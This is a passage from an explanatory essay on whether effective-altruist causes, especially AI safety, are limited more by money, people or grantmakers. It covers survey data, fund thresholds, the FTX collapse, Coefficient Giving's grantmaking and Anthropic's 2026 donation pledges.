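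He then argued that most of the causes effective altruists already supported needed people more than money. In AI safety, two university centres had raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought necessary to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to pay for researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. Some funders worried instead that the research might not be tractable at all. They wanted someone to show that progress was possible, which neither money nor recruits would automatically do.

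Todd also expected money to grow faster than the number of people who could use it. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, and that Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion. He knew of nothing that would expand direct work as quickly. Money can move to a new project almost at once, but a team takes years to train and earn a funder's trust. He concluded that more people should switch from earning to give to working in research, policy and management.

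Suppose an organisation pays a researcher $100,000 a year and would need $1 million in donations to make up for losing them for three years. It would also save $300,000 in salary, so it values those three years of work at about $1.3 million, more than four times what it pays. By Todd's definition, the organisation is talent-constrained. If the researcher could instead work in finance and donate $200,000 a year, they would give $600,000 over the three years. That is less than the $1 million the organisation would need, so they should apparently stay in research.

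That depends on who else would do the work. If the organisation could have hired someone whose three years were worth $1.1 million, the researcher adds only $200,000, and the $600,000 looks better. It also depends on how useful money is to the organisation. If it has so much that an extra dollar does a third as much good there as at another charity, its $1 million does only as much good as about $333,000 at the other charity.

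### Would higher pay close the gap?

Vipul Naik objected that an organisation that values someone's work at over $400,000 a year could offer $200,000 and still get work it values at more than twice the salary. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* summarises this as the suggestion that organisations might not be paying enough.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) put the question to leaders of such organisations. One said qualified candidates "just don't really exist." Others worried that existing staff would resent newcomers on higher pay, so everyone would need a rise. But one leader favoured raising salaries and recruiting harder, since many good candidates probably didn't know about the jobs.

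Another leader guessed that 50% higher salaries would win over one more candidate in ten and make existing staff perhaps 5–10% more productive. Suppose ten people earn $100,000 each and do work worth $433,000 a year each, as in the example above. Raising their salaries costs $500,000 a year, and hiring an eleventh person costs another $150,000. The new person adds work worth $433,000, and a 5% improvement from the other ten adds about $217,000, so the organisation breaks even. With a 10% improvement, it gains more than $200,000 a year. If leaders valued their staff this highly, even this pessimistic guess would not rule out paying more.

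Todd replied that some of what organisations needed was hard to buy at any salary. Few people were interested in AI safety research, and the skills took years to learn. A funder also can't easily tell from day to day whether research on a vaguely defined problem is going well, so it needs researchers who care about the problem themselves. But Todd accepted that there is always some exchange rate between money and people. Higher pay might draw more students into the field and have its main effect years later, once experienced researchers had found time to train them, so he and Naik could both be right over different periods.

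### What leaders said their hires were worth

The 2017 survey was answered by 38 people, mostly senior staff at 17 organisations linked to effective altruism, including MIRI, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) repeated the survey with 37 people. Both surveys included a question about how much money an organisation would need in return for losing a typical recent hire for three years, though the wording changed slightly. Between 23 and 27 people answered each version of the question.

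| Compensation for losing a hire for three years | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, average | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, average | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |

80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. In 2018, leaders rated themselves 2.8 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint on a scale from 0 to 4. Eighteen people also said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to bring into the community someone able to get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and the median answer was $2.5 million. These answers may not be comparable, because some people could have assumed the money would come out of that year's grants for similar work, and others that it would come out of Open Philanthropy's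 "last dollar".

These valuations only resemble GiveWell's test, because a leader who puts a price on losing a colleague has not said what the organisation would do with another $1 million. Two of the 2017 questions came closer. Leaders' median estimate was that they could do 28% more good with twice the funding over three years, and 40% more with twice the pool of applicants. Twenty people also guessed how much good a well-informed donor in the community could do with $1 billion compared with $100 million, and the median guess was 4.5 times as much. That implies that the extra $900 million would do about 39% as much good per dollar as the first $100 million, which is a steep drop but still leaves substantial room for more funding.

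Readers soon asked why organisations that valued their staff so highly were turning away good applicants. In October 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on...* (EA stands for effective altruism) replied that the survey had asked about people whom an organisation had already found, trained and learned to trust. A new recruit would take up managers' time and might not work out. A small organisation could add only a few people a year, however many applied. One commenter concluded that the organisations lacked the capacity to "deploy additional talent", rather than the talent itself. In GiveWell's terms, they lacked the absorptive capacity for more people, as AMF had lacked it for more money in 2013.

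Another commenter argued that if hiring was so costly, that was a reason to earn to give instead. The survey's author replied that donations for new staff ran into the same costs, and admitted that asking about past hires had probably been a mistake. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours said that most respondents seemed to have thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes, and that mistakes had probably pushed the figures up. It added that some organisations could raise money so easily that they cared little about an extra donation.

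The same article showed how management costs magnify small differences between candidates. If a manager's time costs $100,000 a year per recruit, someone who produces $150,000 of value adds $50,000 net, and someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The first produces 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation. An organisation can therefore value its last hire highly and still have good reason to reject the runner-up.

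### Rejected applicants and the vetting problem

Some readers had taken "talent-constrained" to mean that they would easily find jobs. In the 2019 post *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an anonymous applicant listed 20 positions they had applied for in twelve months without an offer. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had received more than 800 applications for its research analyst jobs and hired five people. Muehlhauser, who now worked there, wrote that even after a long application process, Open Philanthropy could not tell in most cases who was a good fit until about two months into a paid trial.

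A field can have hundreds of bright graduates who want junior jobs and still lack people who can lead a research team. A long queue for a junior job therefore doesn't disprove a shortage, and neither do one person's rejections. Todd had already moved towards this view in November 2018, when 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* said that problem areas lacked specific skills and were rarely short of talent in general, and that the confusion was partly 80,000 Hours' own fault. *The career and the community* (2019) called the old phrase very misleading and said it had left talented people, especially recent graduates, without jobs and disillusioned.

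Toon Alfrink argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019 that vetting was the real limit. He thought there was money to give and there were people with projects to fund, but grantmakers did not have time to find out which projects were good. 80,000 Hours suggested that year that vetting might also be a key bottleneck in hiring. If vetting was the limit, more money or more applicants would mostly lengthen the queue of undecided applications. The experienced people who could shorten the queue were often the ones that research groups wanted as managers.

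### The funding overhang

By 2021 the money Todd had expected had arrived. In July he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to causes favoured by effective altruists, a sum that had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. The number of people had grown more slowly, to about 7,400 active members. Donors were giving away roughly $420 million a year, less than 1% of the total. At the 5% return Todd had assumed in 2015, $46 billion would earn $2.3 billion a year, so the total would keep growing even if donors gave away five times as much. He called this a funding overhang, meaning that committed money had built up faster than people had found good uses for it.

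Most of the $46 billion belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna and to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Much of it was shares in their companies, whose value was estimated and could fall. The total also covered every cause, including global health, where GiveDirectly alone could have used billions. The overhang existed only because donors wanted to do much better than cash transfers, and its size was little evidence of how much money AI safety could use.

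### The Future Fund tries to spend faster

In February 2022, FTX's founders launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. It particularly wanted projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, since a funder with few staff can spend far more through one large project than through a hundred small ones. To get around the shortage of people to vet projects, it gave more than a hundred people budgets to make their own grants. It also invited applications from anyone.

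By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The average was about $500,000, far smaller than the huge projects it was looking for. The fund had shown that it could approve grants quickly, but it had not shown that the recipients could use the money well, a distinction GiveWell had learned with AMF.

Some effective altruists worried about waste. George Rosenfeld argued in April that free spending made the movement look bad and gave people a motive to agree with funders. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement and an adviser to the Future Fund, wrote in May that he feared both extravagance and leaving good work unfunded. Slower, more careful grants would waste less money, but if AI was advancing quickly, a good project funded three years late might be of little use.

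In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, and that the field had spent around $50 million in 2020. These figures showed the field's size but not what another $50 million would achieve. VillageReach could name the provinces it would enter at each level of funding. For AI safety, donors would have needed similar plans from dozens of research groups, a way to avoid counting the same scarce supervisors in more than one plan, and an agreed standard for good research. The Future Fund's grants might eventually have supplied some of the evidence, but most were months old when FTX went bankrupt in November.

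## November 2022–December 2026: AI safety funding after the FTX collapse

FTX's bankruptcy ended the Future Fund, which had supported several causes, so only part of the lost money would have gone to AI safety. But some groups had counted on grants that never arrived, and FTX's bankruptcy estate clawed back money from others, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer. People had also quit well-paid jobs to start AI safety groups. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career choices they would regret. Funding for AI safety fell back to roughly its old level, but many more people were now looking for grants.

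### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, paused most new grants for AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the growth of effective altruism. It also had less money because shares in Facebook's parent company had fallen. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy had set a new standard for grants.

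Staff ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, as GiveWell had done with funding gaps. Karnofsky then considered how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend. At a real return of 5%, a funder that spends 8% of its starting capital each year runs out in about 20 years, while one that spends 5.5% lasts about 50. He set the bar so that spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace.

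About 40% of the money granted in those 18 months would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30% would have cleared it under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky still expected total spending to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. Even groups whose plans had not changed had larger funding gaps, because they could expect much less from other funders.

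Outside donors could make little use of the new bar because Open Philanthropy defined it by comparison with particular past grants and did not publish the ranking. Karnofsky said he had seen several attempts to estimate the good done per dollar, but did not trust the results enough to act on them.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund would do with more

In July 2023, John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote that grantmakers had for years told him they had more money than promising people to fund. Now he was hearing that one recent funding round had drawn far more good applications than it could fund. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said he was passing on casual conversation. He thought that if the shortage lasted, earning to give might become useful again and grants to train beginners would make less sense.

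Better evidence came in August from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term prospects. In the year to March 2023, it had received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average clears a threshold. The threshold had been 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, and it now stood at 2.9. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up the cost from the top. They then blended real applications into fictional examples of what each level of funding would add:

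| Raised over six months | Threshold | Example of a grant this would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | Four months' work by a senior contractor at a leading AI safety group ($40,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a researcher with a doctorate to develop a new way of examining AI models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
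| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year in a new research area for someone whose earlier grant had no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Travel for a student to present a paper the managers don't find very important ($2,000) |

This is a scenario analysis like VillageReach's, because each row refers to the fund's total revenue. The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, so a new donation would pay for projects in the $5 million row, and the best projects would go ahead without it. But donors can't hold the fund to its schedule as easily, because a grantmaker's spending depends on who applies. Zhang and Parikh assumed that applications would keep arriving at the same rate and quality, and a donor can't check whether the fund made a fictional grant.

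The fund had room for more funding partly because its applicants had improved. When its threshold was 2.0, it had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because too few applications met that threshold. By August 2023, it had enough applications of that quality to spend that amount.

Open Philanthropy was also adding $2 to every $1 that others gave the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor's dollar did three dollars' worth of good if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done nothing useful with the $2, but the match added nothing if Open Philanthropy would have spent the money equally well elsewhere. The fund therefore told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of an organisation whose next dollar would do more than a certain multiple of the good that a dollar to the fund would do. That multiple was between one and three, depending on how donors valued Open Philanthropy's money.

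### A partial recovery

By 2025 the shortage had eased for some kinds of work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* (2024) listed projects that the fund's managers had narrowly accepted or rejected, and said extra donations would fund work of similar or slightly lower quality. Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its grants, but according to *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) it was leaving several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Grants that are a small share of its giving can still be most of a recipient's income. Todd noted in 2025 that the groups Good Ventures had stopped funding included MIRI and many Republican-leaning think tanks.

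Technical research did much better. Coefficient Giving's grants for it rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the team making them tripled in size. Coefficient Giving thought it had spent too slowly in 2024, partly because it had struggled to hire senior staff. The team believed that its new grants did about as much good per dollar as the old ones, though it was judging its own work. If it was right, good projects had been waiting for someone to assess them.

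### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026) made the case for hiring more of them. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to grant around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money for AI work that year, and that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy tens of billions within several years. He thought a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

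One reason was that Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could look for gaps in the field, design organisations to fill them and recruit founders. This work takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

A new grantmaker adds less than $30 million in value because, by Muehlhauser's account, the money would usually be granted later anyway. If a dollar granted next year does 80% as much good as a dollar granted now, granting $30 million one year earlier is worth about $6 million. If AI is advancing so fast that next year's dollar does only 30% as much good, granting the money a year earlier is worth $21 million.

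One commenter, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, pointed out that a former Coefficient Giving employee had described the people it needed as relatively senior, perhaps with six or more years' experience. If that was true, the commenter argued, appeals like Muehlhauser's would waste the time of thousands of applicants. Muehlhauser replied that many of the jobs suited recent graduates and named four colleagues hired that way, but said that Coefficient Giving could take on only so many beginners before it needed more managers. Coefficient Giving later told unsuccessful applicants that more than 1,500 people had applied. When someone asked why it didn't hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser gave managers' limited time as one reason, much as 80,000 Hours had in 2019.

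The same commenter named five established organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why they still had funding gaps if money was so plentiful. Muehlhauser suggested that an organisation might be trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving, or that its extra projects might do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might also have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting in the queue. More grantmakers would help with new plans and queues, but they wouldn't help an organisation that needs money from other funders or one whose next project Coefficient Giving has already rejected.

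Another reader estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and 50 made grants, or 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation had ten people, each grantmaker would look after only about three organisations. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. The reader was not convinced, because that number could include almost everyone.

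The disagreement is about whether grantmakers can create good organisations that would not otherwise exist. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders were also scarce, but thought grantmakers could find more by looking for longer. He reported strong success so far but gave no figures. Another commenter argued that if money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, extra grantmakers are useful only if such searching works, and said they had seen no evidence to justify confidence in it. The tripling of technical grants in 2025 supports Muehlhauser's claim about the queue, but is weaker evidence that his plan to find founders would work.

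### Too few people to supervise the beginners

AI safety still had many junior applicants and few experienced people, as it had in 2019. Zurek (2026) found this mismatch across much of the field in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. That is more than the 1,400 people Muehlhauser's critic thought were working in the whole field.

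These newcomers need supervision, and senior researchers who can mentor them are hard to find. Research managers are especially scarce, even though a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Policy groups want people who understand both the technology and government, as well as experienced political operators. Organisations also struggle to hire heads of operations, and without one they may be unable to grow. Jobs for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none have what the employer wants.

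Zurek found no solid evidence either way on whether founders were scarce. The review relied heavily on material from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers and one large fellowship programme, and Zurek had been in the field for only four months. The review is therefore weak independent evidence that grantmakers are scarce. The shortage of mentors has better support, because it also appears in interviews with hiring managers.

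A donor who funds another fellowship for beginners may only add to the number of people waiting for a supervisor. Paying to bring in experienced managers from other fields might reduce that number, but Zurek found few programmes that did this on a large scale.

### Anthropic's money

The AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The company's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). About half the staff take part in a donation programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into its own fund.

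| Source | Estimated value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; sale restrictions last up to a year, though some shares may become available after about six months |
| Stock pledged by staff | $23 billion at $95 | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff | $53 billion at $95 | Depends on the staff pledges |
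| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | Holds the shares, but has no announced timetable for grants |

Very little of this has reached a charity. Anthropic has separately committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. Some employees already have cash, because in February Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Others may put their stock in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity with no deadline for giving it away.

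Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because the founders have not settled on recipients, and global health and animal charities are also hoping for donations. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Even a small share for AI safety would matter, since one per cent of the founders' pledge is $1.12 billion, slightly more than Coefficient Giving expected to grant for AI from Good Ventures in 2026.

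### Giving before the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, argued in December 2025 that the prospect of this money made donations more valuable now. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000 to give. If you split it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving it all now instead raises this year's budget by about 9%, to $1.2 million, and lowers next year's by about 1%, to $10 million.

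The advantage of giving early depends on how quickly returns fall as a charity's budget grows. If every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, a dollar added to $1 million does ten times as much good as a dollar added to $10 million. But if a charity with $1 million this year has only an even chance of getting $10 million next year, and otherwise gets $1 million again, a dollar next year would do, on average, 55% as much good as a dollar this year. That still favors giving early, but much less strongly.

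It fails if the charity can't use the money yet, as AMF couldn't in 2013. It also weakens if the charity can save money for later, or if a large funder evens out the two years by spending more in the first. Coefficient Giving did something similar for GiveWell in 2026. Kaufman particularly favoured gifts that prepare organisations to use larger sums, which is close to GiveWell's idea of capacity-relevant funding. GiveDirectly was already preparing this way. Pollard reports that it had secured investment to supply many more of the mobile phones people need to receive its payments.

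A group that hires ten people for 2027 may have to dismiss them if the expected money doesn't come, as happened to some after FTX collapsed. Kaufman told Transformer that donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face clawbacks like the Future Fund's, even if the AI industry collapsed. Groups would still risk not receiving the donations they expect, and very rich people have historically tended to give modestly at first.

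Kaufman's argument also applies to fewer AI safety groups than it did when he made it. Coefficient Giving planned to grant around $1 billion in 2026, so money was not scarce that year for the groups it favors. The case for giving early is strongest for groups that Coefficient Giving can't or won't fund but new donors might.

### Where money is still short

Political advocacy is the clearest example. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, so advocacy that the company supports can be well funded. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, said that Anthropic's staff were unlikely to give much to groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which both want to halt the race to build more powerful AI.

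METR, which tests AI companies' models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. A large increase in Anthropic money would therefore do little for METR directly, though it might free other donors to give more. Coefficient Giving is not a perfectly neutral alternative, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally.

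Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants, because outside donors can support work that Good Ventures can't. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract such donors, so it had an incentive to overstate the figure, but the estimate is consistent with the funding gaps left by Good Ventures' restrictions and withdrawals.

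Established technical research groups and fellowships for beginners generally don't seem short of money. They have a greater need for experienced people, and some need faster decisions from grantmakers. Lobbying groups, critics of the AI companies and evaluators that must refuse industry money probably have room for more funding. A donor would still need to ask each of them what it would do with the next $100,000, because large funders also reject weak projects.
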